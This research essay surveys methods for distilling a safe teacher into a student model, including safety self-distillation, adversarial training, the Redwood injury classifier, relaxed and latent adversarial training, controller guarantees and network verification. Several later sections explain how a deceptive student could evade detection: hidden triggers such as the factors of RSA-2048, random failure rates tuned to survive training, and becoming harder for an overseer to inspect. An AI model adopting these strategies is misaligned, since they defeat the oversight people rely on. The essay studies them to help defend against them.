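Two recent methods improve safety by using a modified copy of the student as its teacher. One is OPSA, from Fu, Yu and colleagues' *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Its teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives an instruction to behave safely. The student learns by on-policy distillation without seeing that instruction. For harmless requests, the teacher instead receives an instruction to be helpful, which discourages unnecessary refusals.

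In the OPSA experiments, the safe teacher and the original model differed most in the first ten tokens of a response, which usually determine whether the model helps or refuses. Those ten tokens make up only 2 per cent of a 500-token response. Ordinary fine-tuning on complete safe answers gives them no extra weight, even when the model wrote the answers itself, and the fine-tuned model still differed substantially from the teacher on these tokens. OPSA reduced this difference further.

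A safety instruction is useful only if it changes the teacher's behaviour, so Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a test of three instructions on each of three models, this rate ranged from 9 to 78 per cent, and a higher rate always led to a safer student. This order would occur by chance one time in six on any single model, so one model's result is weak evidence, but the order held for all three.

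Across five reasoning models, OPSA gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than fine-tuning on safe answers from the model itself or from a larger teacher. The largest gains were 8.85 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 points for one with 0.6 billion. The improvement persisted against attacks that adapted to the model.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes. Its teacher is a copy of the model with internal activations shifted so strongly towards refusal that it also refuses harmless requests. The researchers identify the 50 tokens whose probabilities this shift raises most consistently, then train the student on only 100 harmful requests, using a reverse KL loss restricted to those tokens. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across seven tests and the average score on five tests of general ability.

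| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.64 | 63.18 |

The method cut successful attacks by about two-thirds for the Qwen models. The gains for the Llama models were small, and at least one competing method made each Llama model safer than this one did. The competing method that made Llama-3.2-3B safest also reduced its general ability by almost six points.

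SafeSteer's shortened loss leaves out some tokens, so it is no longer a divergence, and minimizing it does not make the student match its teacher. Li and colleagues write each term as q log(q/p), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token. This term is lowest when q is p/e, or about 37 per cent of p. If the teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student does so with probability 0.33. SafeSteer can make refusals more common without making the student a close copy of its teacher, so it would do little to extend a theorem about the teacher to the student.

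## Can adversarial training remove the remaining disagreements?

Most of the training methods so far reduce a student's average disagreement with its teacher, so a student can score well and still go badly wrong in a few rare situations. In adversarial training, a person or program called the adversary searches for those situations, and engineers train the student on what it finds. For distillation, the ideal version solves

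minimize over students S: the maximum, over allowed inputs x, of D(T(x), S(x)).

T(x) and S(x) are the action probabilities that the teacher and student give for the input x, which may be a whole history, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This objective uses the maximum of D, whereas ordinary distillation uses its average over the training distribution.

A low maximum could preserve even guarantees about rare events. Suppose that on every allowed history the student gives no action more than 1.001 times the teacher's probability. Over 1000 steps, these factors multiply to at most about 2.7, so if the teacher's catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁹ per run, the student's is below 3 × 10⁻⁹. But this depends on the choice of D. If D is total variation distance and engineers know only that it is at most 0.001 at every step, the student could cause a catastrophe in about 63 per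 cent of runs.

### Letting the teacher answer the adversary

The training loop resembles DAgger, except that an adversary chooses the situations:

1. Engineers distil the teacher into a student in the ordinary way.
2. The adversary searches the allowed inputs for cases where student and teacher disagree.
3. Engineers run the teacher on these inputs and record its answers.
4. The student trains on the new examples together with the old ones.
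5. The loop repeats until the adversary finds nothing more within its budget.

Distillation has an advantage in step 3. Adversarial training usually needs a person to judge each new example, or an assumption that a small change to an input leaves the right answer unchanged. In distillation, a teacher that is a working program can label whatever the adversary finds. Gadipudi and colleagues did a simple version of this with near-collision states for their drones, although they sampled those states instead of searching for the student's mistakes.

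The advantage disappears if nobody can run the teacher, and it shrinks if the teacher is slow. Suppose a planner takes 1.5 seconds per answer and the adversary makes 20 attempts for each of a million training examples. Running the planner on every attempt would take one computer about 350 days. Running it only on the final inputs would take about 17 days, but the adversary would then have to predict where the two disagree from the student alone.

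Even a search that uses a lot of compute gives only a lower limit on the largest disagreement, because the adversary may have missed a larger one. For example, nine rounds of attack and defence did not protect a Go-playing program from the next adversary.

### Robust distillation of image classifiers

Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, which often misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) first tested whether ordinary distillation preserves resistance to such changes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a standard attack that alters an image in 20 steps to mislead the network being tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Every student in it had the same small architecture and was trained only on unaltered images.

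| Teacher | Teacher, ordinary images | Student, ordinary images | Teacher, under attack | Student, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54 | 76.86 | 44.46 | 38.21 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41 | 92.49 | 45.75 | 5.46 |
| WideResNet, TRADES (a variant) | 84.92 | 85.60 | 56.61 | 21.69 |

All three students did at least as well as their teachers on ordinary images, but two lost most of their teachers' robustness, a loss that tests on ordinary images would not have revealed.

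Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, ARD, alters each training image to increase the student's error, then trains the student to give the answer the teacher gives for the original image. With the ResNet18 teacher, this raised the student's accuracy under attack from 38.21 to 50.22 per cent, higher than the teacher's own. The student did better than its teacher because ARD doesn't train it to copy the teacher's answers for altered images. ARD assumes instead that a slight change to the input leaves the right answer the same. This is reasonable for a photograph of a cat, but a small change in a robot's input may mean that someone has stepped closer, which changes the right action.

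A later method, AdaAD, is closer to the minimax objective. Its adversary looks for the altered image on which student and teacher differ most, and the teacher then labels that image (*Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, 2024). This requires running the teacher throughout the search. According to *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), AdaAD's students become significantly less robust if the adversary attacks the student alone. That paper's method, IGDM, gets competitive results without the teacher in the search, which would help when the teacher is slow.

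Choosing a more robust teacher does not reliably help. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the problem to training images that a given student cannot learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods, and looked for images that all 60 got wrong. Out of 50,000 images, they found 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for a much larger one. A teacher with more capacity may classify these images confidently by using features that the student cannot represent. The student can then match the teacher only by memorizing irrelevant details of each image.

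Lee and Chung prove that a teacher's confidence about images the student cannot learn to classify can worsen the student's answers on other images. In their simplified model, the student has two layers and cannot detect one of two useful features. If the teacher is uncertain about images with that feature, the student's error under attack approaches zero on the remaining images. If the teacher is confident about the images with that feature, the student's error on the remaining images stays near one half or higher, even though it has learned the feature it needs there.

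Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. They compared a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images with one that was uncertain, using ARD, AdaAD, IGDM and two other methods. On average, students of the confident teacher classified 40.7 per cent of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 50.6 per cent for students of the uncertain one. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but the relation with uncertainty held across a larger collection of public models. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent trend when it sorted results by the teacher's architecture, so the student's size is not the whole explanation.

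When a planner with a safety proof always brakes in some situation, it gives the student a target with no uncertainty. If the student cannot represent the reason for braking, training it harder on that situation may make it behave worse in others. Engineers could soften the target by giving other actions some probability where the student struggles, but the student would then be copying a different policy, perhaps in the situations where the safety guarantee matters most. Using a larger student is safer if it can run fast enough.

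These classifiers still misclassify about half the images under attack, even though the attacks change each image only slightly. The figures also cover only the attacks that researchers tried. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) aims for certified bounds, which hold for every change within a stated limit.

### Redwood Research's injury experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) let their adversaries write anything they liked, because most dangerous mistakes by an agent would not involve an imperceptible change to a familiar input. Their team at Redwood Research wanted a system that continues a story by one sentence without ever introducing a new physical injury. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it flagged as possibly containing an injury. The team trained the classifier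 on the judgements of human labellers, so in distillation terms the labellers were a slow teacher and the classifier a fast student.

The initial classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled examples from fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand, watching the classifier's score as they worked, and produced 1,492 examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these, which gave another 12,514.
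- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, adding 4,904.

The labellers checked all of these, and the team trained new classifiers on the results. The team also set the system to reject any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2 per cent. This threshold removed about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories.

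Without a filter, about 2.4 per cent of the language model's sentences introduced an injury. The initial classifier reduced this to about 0.003 per cent, and the final one to about 0.002 per cent. Ordinary training and the strict threshold therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, before any adversarial training. Each classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples in the test set, too few to tell their failure rates apart.

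Adversarial training made failures harder to find. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time a contractor needed to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This is a real improvement against those attacks, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since contractors still found failures in under an hour on average.

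In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research acknowledged that its first blog post about the project had been too positive and that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated even blatant failures. After about 40 minutes of work, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent probability of containing an injury.

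Redwood Research does not regard this as proof that adversarial training cannot work. The classifiers were too small to learn much from the adversarial examples, most of which were borderline cases. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with its best tool. A teacher that is a program would make some of these problems easier to fix, because it could label new examples immediately and the student could train on them in many small rounds. For similar reasons, the team moved on to tasks that a computer can check.

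### Failures that no search can produce

An adversary cannot find some failures, however many examples it tries. A deceptive student that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them first. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger points out that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. For example, a student might wait for convincing evidence of some future event, or for a date after training ends.

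An adversary might even know about such a condition without being able to meet it. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, gives an example from the Redwood paper. The SHA-256 function turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose the adversary reads the student's weights and discovers that the student misbehaves whenever the first 80 bits of the function's output are zero. Finding such an input by trial and error would take about 10²⁴ attempts.

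A deceptive student that cannot distinguish deployment from training might fail at random instead. Suppose the student makes a million decisions in training and 100 million in deployment, and engineers remove it if it fails once in training. To have the best chance of surviving training and then failing at least once in deployment, it should fail about once in 22 million decisions. It then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving training and, if it does, a 99 per cent chance of failing in deployment. Searching for bad inputs doesn't help because no input is worse than any other. Comparing the student's full probabilities with the teacher's might reveal the small extra probability on a bad action, but not if the student takes its randomness from irrelevant details of the input.

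### Describing an input instead of constructing it

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a set of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer, which may be a person assisted by many model calls, then estimates how likely the student is to act unacceptably on inputs that fit the description.

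A student can behave differently from its teacher without behaving unacceptably. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano wants a standard that is enough for safety when average performance is also good, and that does not make the task much harder to learn. If the teacher is a planner, engineers might count only violations of its safety constraint as unacceptable. The student could then differ from the planner in harmless ways, so it would have much less to get exactly right.

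In Christiano's version, designers have to restrict which descriptions the adversary may use. No student could satisfy an adversary that was free to propose "inputs that would make the student want to kill everyone". Hubinger removes most of the need for this restriction by also asking how likely the description is to come true. For any description α,

P(unacceptable) ≥ P(α) × P(unacceptable given α),

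where P(α) is the probability that the student meets an input fitting α during deployment. The two sides are equal if α covers every case in which the student would act unacceptably. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training penalizes the student by the overseer's estimate of that product.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the student will ever see the factors of RSA-2048, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then act unacceptably. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.002. The overseer can treat the description as irrelevant to the student's behaviour if it inspects the network and finds nothing that could recognise the factors. If the second probability then falls to one in a million, the penalty falls to 10⁻⁸.

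The overseer can be fairly uncertain about the first probability, but it needs some idea of what deployment will be like. The second is much harder to estimate because nobody can produce an input to test. The overseer has to examine the network's internals, using transparency tools that show what the student knows, what its decisions depend on and how it would act in situations that engineers cannot create. Hubinger considers three ways to make this possible: inspecting the trained network, rewarding it for being easy to understand, and choosing an architecture with separate parts for separate functions.

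An overseer that cannot understand a student should remain suspicious of it, so opaque students get a high penalty. This makes it less important for the adversary to find a convincing case against them. But training can succeed only if it can find a capable student that the overseer understands well enough to trust. Hubinger thinks this is the most critical condition, and nobody knows whether it holds for networks large enough to copy a sophisticated planner.

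The overseer must also be trustworthy. In Hubinger's scheme it is an amplified version of the student, so a flaw in the student could also affect the overseer. He suggests using an earlier version that engineers already trust. If it finds a problem, they can search back through saved copies for the step where the problem appeared and retrain from just before it. Even if the teacher has a safety theorem, the student still needs an overseer, because the theorem does not cover the student's weights. But the theorem can at least define unacceptable behaviour precisely.

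### Perturbing the student's internal activations

Latent adversarial training is the closest working method to this proposal. The adversary leaves the input alone and changes the network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let f(x) be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the network. The student then minimizes the average over training inputs x of

the maximum, over changes δ of size at most r, of D(T(x), g(f(x) + δ)).

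A student that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must have some internal state that represents their presence, and the adversary may be able to produce that state without knowing the factors. Suppose one activation is normally 0 and the student misbehaves when it exceeds 1. An adversary that can change the activation by 2 will expose the misbehaviour, so that training can act on it, but an adversary limited to a change of 0.5 will find nothing. Engineers don't know in advance how large a change the adversary needs to make or which layer it should attack.

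Experiments with language models gave the method some early support. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks. It also helped to remove backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) without the trainers knowing the trigger. Other researchers had planted these backdoors, so the results don't show that the method would remove a goal that a network had developed and learned to conceal.

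Distillation makes the method harder to apply because the teacher can label inputs but not altered activations. The formula above uses the teacher's answer for the original input, which trains the student to ignore the change. This is right if the change imitates a trigger that should not affect behavior, but another change of the same size might represent "someone is in the doorway", and a student that learned to ignore that would be less safe. Engineers can avoid some of this problem by penalizing only actions that would be unacceptable whatever the activations represented. Large changes may also produce activations that no real input could cause, and the student then uses capacity on situations it will never encounter.

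### Removing a failure or hiding it

When the adversary can no longer find a failure, training may have removed it, or the student may have learned to avoid it only on the kinds of inputs the adversary tries. Redwood Research suspected that the second explanation accounted for much of its classifier's apparent gain. The adversarial examples had recognizable features, and the classifier may have learned to flag passages with those features more readily without becoming more reliable on other passages. More harmfully, a deceptive student could become better at distinguishing an adversary's fake trigger from a real one.

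Training against an overseer carries a similar risk. The penalty depends on the overseer's estimate, so the student can reduce the penalty either by becoming safer or by becoming harder for the overseer to read correctly. Training against attacks on activations can fail in the same way if the student's trigger moves to a layer that the adversary does not change.

Engineers can test for this by keeping some adversaries and inspection tools out of training. If a student resists the attacks it trained on but still fails against new ones about as often as before, the training has probably taught it to recognise those attacks. If a held-out attack exposes a failure, adding that attack to the training data may fix the problem. But if the same attack later finds no failures, that is much weaker evidence that none remain. Engineers need a new attack for the next test, and they may run out of good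 ones while the student still has failures.

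## When can agreement with the teacher be proved?

If an adversary searches for the student's mistakes and finds none, engineers still don't know how often the student makes them. Random testing puts an upper limit on that rate. A student that fails with probability p per trial passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶, they need about three million trials, which would take one machine nearly six years at a minute per trial. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

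The limit covers only the student that engineers tested, and only if the trials come from the same distribution as deployment. If they retrain the student after a failure, they have to start counting trials from zero again. A proof can cover situations that nobody sampled, but it needs an exact statement of what the student must do.

### A teacher designed to tolerate a student

The clearest examples of students that inherit a guarantee come from model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, minimizing a cost function while keeping every predicted state within its limits. It applies only the first input of the plan, measures the new state and plans again.

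Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, changed the teacher before they copied it. They chose a tolerance η and designed the controller to stay safe even if every input it applies is wrong by up to η. The theorem about this controller then also covers any student that satisfies

|S(x) − T(x)| ≤ η

in every state x the system passes through, where S(x) and T(x) are the inputs that student and teacher choose. Such a student keeps the system within its limits and brings it close to its target.

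The controller gains this tolerance by planning with tighter limits than the real ones. Suppose an input error can push a cart at most 1 centimetre off course per step, and the controller's corrections remove a tenth of any displacement at each step. The cart is then never more than 10 centimetres off course, so a controller that has to keep it within a metre of a point can plan to keep it within 90 centimetres.

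Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical tank with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller sets the coolant flow between 0 and 2, and they chose η = 0.0051, about 0.25 per cent of that range. The controller plans 180 steps ahead, and by the end of the plan its limits are about 27 per cent tighter than the real ones. They ran the controller on a fine grid of states and trained a small network on the resulting 1.6 million outputs.

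To validate the network, they let it control the tank from random starting states. A trajectory passed if the error stayed within η until the tank reached a region where a simpler controller is provably safe. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true pass rate is at least

observed pass rate − √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

Of n = 34,980 trajectories, 99.87 per cent passed. With δ = 0.01 the correction is 0.87 percentage points, so with 99 per cent confidence the student is safe from at least 99 per cent of starting states. The procedure ran for about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the controller.

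This guarantee is much weaker than the teacher's, which covers every starting state from which the controller can find a plan. The test measures agreement, not accidents, so some of the failed trajectories may have been safe. Hoeffding's inequality is also inefficient for rare failures. Proving a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ with 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.6 trillion trajectories without a failure, while an exact calculation requires 4.6 million. The procedure also lets engineers add trajectories until the test passes, which makes the stated confidence slightly too high unless they correct for the repeated tests.

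The choice of teacher made this result possible. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that, with an earlier controller design, η could have been at most 10⁻⁴¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent a difference that small between two numbers near 1. The earlier design also had a safety theorem, but the theorem allowed too little error for a trained network to replace the controller.

The same approach might work for other teachers. For example, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent makes a safety hand-over when a certain value reaches −1. If a student could estimate that value to within 0.1, designers could make the student hand over at −0.9 instead, and it would never hand over too late. However, the limit on the student's error would have to hold in every situation, and someone would have to prove that the agent's guarantees survive the extra hand-overs.

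In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot arm, where the network was about a hundred times faster than the controller it imitated. They also changed the validation test to allow for differences between the robot and the model of it.

### From sampled states to every state

Later work replaces the statistical test with a limit on how quickly the teacher's and student's outputs can change between training states. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) uses such a limit to decide how densely to sample the controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) extends it to controllers whose output is smooth only within separate regions.

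Let x′ be the training state nearest to x, and let ε be the student's largest error on the training states. Suppose that the teacher's output changes by at most K times the distance between two states, and the student's by at most M times. By the triangle inequality,

|S(x) − T(x)| ≤ (K + M) × |x − x′| + ε.

In a simulated reactor with four state variables, K was 3.15, M was 3.5 and ε was at most 0.01. To keep the error below a tolerance of 0.05, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training state, which required 6,417,883 training states. In 100 test runs, the largest error was 0.00086, nearly sixty times smaller than the tolerance, and neither the student nor the teacher broke a constraint.

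The number of training states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In this example, each further variable would multiply the number by at least about 67. Eight variables would require more than 10¹⁴ queries to the controller, which would take one processor over 80,000 years at the controller's measured speed.

The reactor example is also not a complete proof. Training enforced the limit M, which the network's weights determine, but the researchers only estimated K, using 10,000 sampled states. A controller's response can become much steeper where a new constraint takes effect, and the sample may miss those places. The theorem also requires x′ to lie in the same smooth region as x, and the researchers acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this.

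A larger tolerance reduces the number of samples but makes the teacher more cautious. In a second example, a drone's thrust can range from −30 to 30 newtons and the tolerance is 3 newtons. By the end of a 30-step plan, the tightened limits have removed about 31 per cent of the permitted altitude range and 37 per cent of the permitted speed range.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give an upper bound on how much worse a learned controller's plans perform on the control objective than the best possible plans. The bound may fail in a small share of states because part of their method relies on sampling. They point out that it therefore doesn't establish stability by itself. A system could start in a state where the bound holds and move into one where it doesn't. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this problem by testing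 whole trajectories.

### Bounding a network over a range of inputs

Engineers can also calculate limits on a network's output directly from its weights. Take a tiny network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, so its true range is [0, 0.5].

Interval arithmetic replaces each unit with the lowest and highest values it can take. The first unit lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so their difference lies in [−0.5, 1]. This interval is correct but three times too wide. To reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

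Convex relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). These lines enclose the unit's behaviour in a convex region. For the second unit, the upper line is 0.5x and, with α = 1, the lower line is x − 0.5. The first unit equals x throughout the range. Hence f(x) is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These bounds give the exact range. Choosing α = 0 would have loosened the upper limit to 1.

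When the limits are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, discards those where it can prove the property, and splits the rest again until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can split on whether a particular ReLU is active, which makes that unit linear in each case. Forty undecided units could require 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion, but good limits usually eliminate most of them early.

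Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams entered in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the α of each unit by gradient ascent and combines the resulting limits with branch and bound on graphics processors.

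The 2026 problems involved networks of very different sizes, from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But in a typical problem, the verifier only has to determine whether small changes to one image can change its label. A proof for one image doesn't apply to other images, so it is much narrower than a guarantee that covers every state a student may encounter. Verifiers can therefore do less for distillation than the sizes of these networks suggest.

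Rounding is a further difficulty because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a deployed network uses finite-precision arithmetic and its output can vary slightly with the software and hardware. The 2026 competition therefore had a separate category for counterexamples that violate a property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Designers can reduce the problem by proving the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

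### Training a student that is easy to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. On the same range of inputs,

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)

equals f(x) everywhere. Its single unit lies in [0, 0.5], so simple interval arithmetic already gives the exact range. Certified training steers a network towards forms like g by including the calculated worst-case limit in the loss. Alsmeier and colleagues do something similar when they restrict the weights during training to keep M at or below 3.5. Certified training usually costs some accuracy, because it also penalizes networks that behave well but are hard to bound.

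Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed the type of student instead. Their method, VIPER, distils a trained network into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, but trains more often on states where the teacher's value estimates indicate that a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a perfect player with 769 nodes, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967.

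Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a tree with 31 nodes never loses a simplified version of Pong. They only had to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so the result extends to games of any length. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The teacher did not make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it. They added one node to the tree to correct it, and the verifier then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

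The proof is about the tree's behaviour in the game, so it does not require the tree to match its teacher everywhere. The teacher still matters. In another experiment, VIPER trained a tree to copy a network that balanced a pole on a cart, and both got perfect scores. Neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to switch to a teacher with a stability guarantee near the balance point. Using a close approximation of the physics, they could then prove that its student was stable in a small region near that point.

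VIPER's trees received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of an image, so the proofs don't cover the program that extracts those numbers. For real Atari Pong, the researchers had no exact model of the game, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. They could only check how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action. Trees also grow quickly on harder tasks. One that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below its teacher. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot follow the decisions of such deep trees, even though a computer can list the rules behind each one.

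### When there is nothing to verify against

All these methods need a formal specification, as do run-time shields. "The ball never gets past the paddle" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the model never helps with a harmful request".

Designers could use the teacher as the specification and try to prove that the student always agrees with it. The verifier then needs a description of both. The standard format for verification problems has allowed several networks in one problem since 2026, so such a proof is possible in principle when the teacher is also a network. A planner is harder to encode because it solves an optimization problem to produce each answer. Wang and colleagues cite a method that computes the worst-case error exactly for linear systems. Nonlinear systems are harder because their optimization problems can have many local solutions. An incomputable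 agent cannot be encoded, but designers may still be able to verify that the student has a property guaranteed by the agent's theorem.

Size is the remaining obstacle. A student that imitates a learning agent must take a long history as input. If each step supplies ten numbers, a history of 1000 steps has 10,000 inputs, compared with two or four for the chemical reactors. Large language models can also have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG16.

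### Estimating rare failures from the weights

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is working on estimates for cases where proof is out of reach. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes the plan:

1. Monitor training and record the structure it adds to the network.
2. Use this structure to improve a program that estimates the network's behaviour from its weights.
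3. Combine the program with a description of the likely inputs to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

Unlike random testing, this would not require anyone to observe a catastrophe, or even to find an input that causes one.

For the small network f, an average is easier to calculate than a range. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first unit averages 0.5 and the second 0.125. The output therefore averages exactly 0.375, even though interval arithmetic gave a poor range. ARC's method for simple layered networks calculates each layer's averages, variances and higher statistics from the previous layer's. For normally distributed inputs, it estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. This holds on average over networks with random weights.

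Rare failures in trained networks are harder to estimate. Suppose a student causes an accident when two internal signals are active together, and each is active on one input in 100,000. If the signals are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low for any practical test to measure. But if training has linked the signals so that they always activate together, the rate is 10⁻⁵, and an estimator that assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of 100,000. ARC hopes to correct such errors by identifying the structure that links the signals, but an ARC researcher says the organization doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

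It may not be possible to recover that structure from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. This is why ARC wants to monitor training from the start. Engineers who distil a teacher can do this because they run the training themselves.

ARC also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which may be slow or impractical to compute. A teacher's theorem could supply part of that definition. For example, one could estimate how often the student causes an event covered by Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem before a mentor does. This estimate would still be heuristic. A guarantee would require a bound on its error for the particular student, which average accuracy over random networks does not provide.
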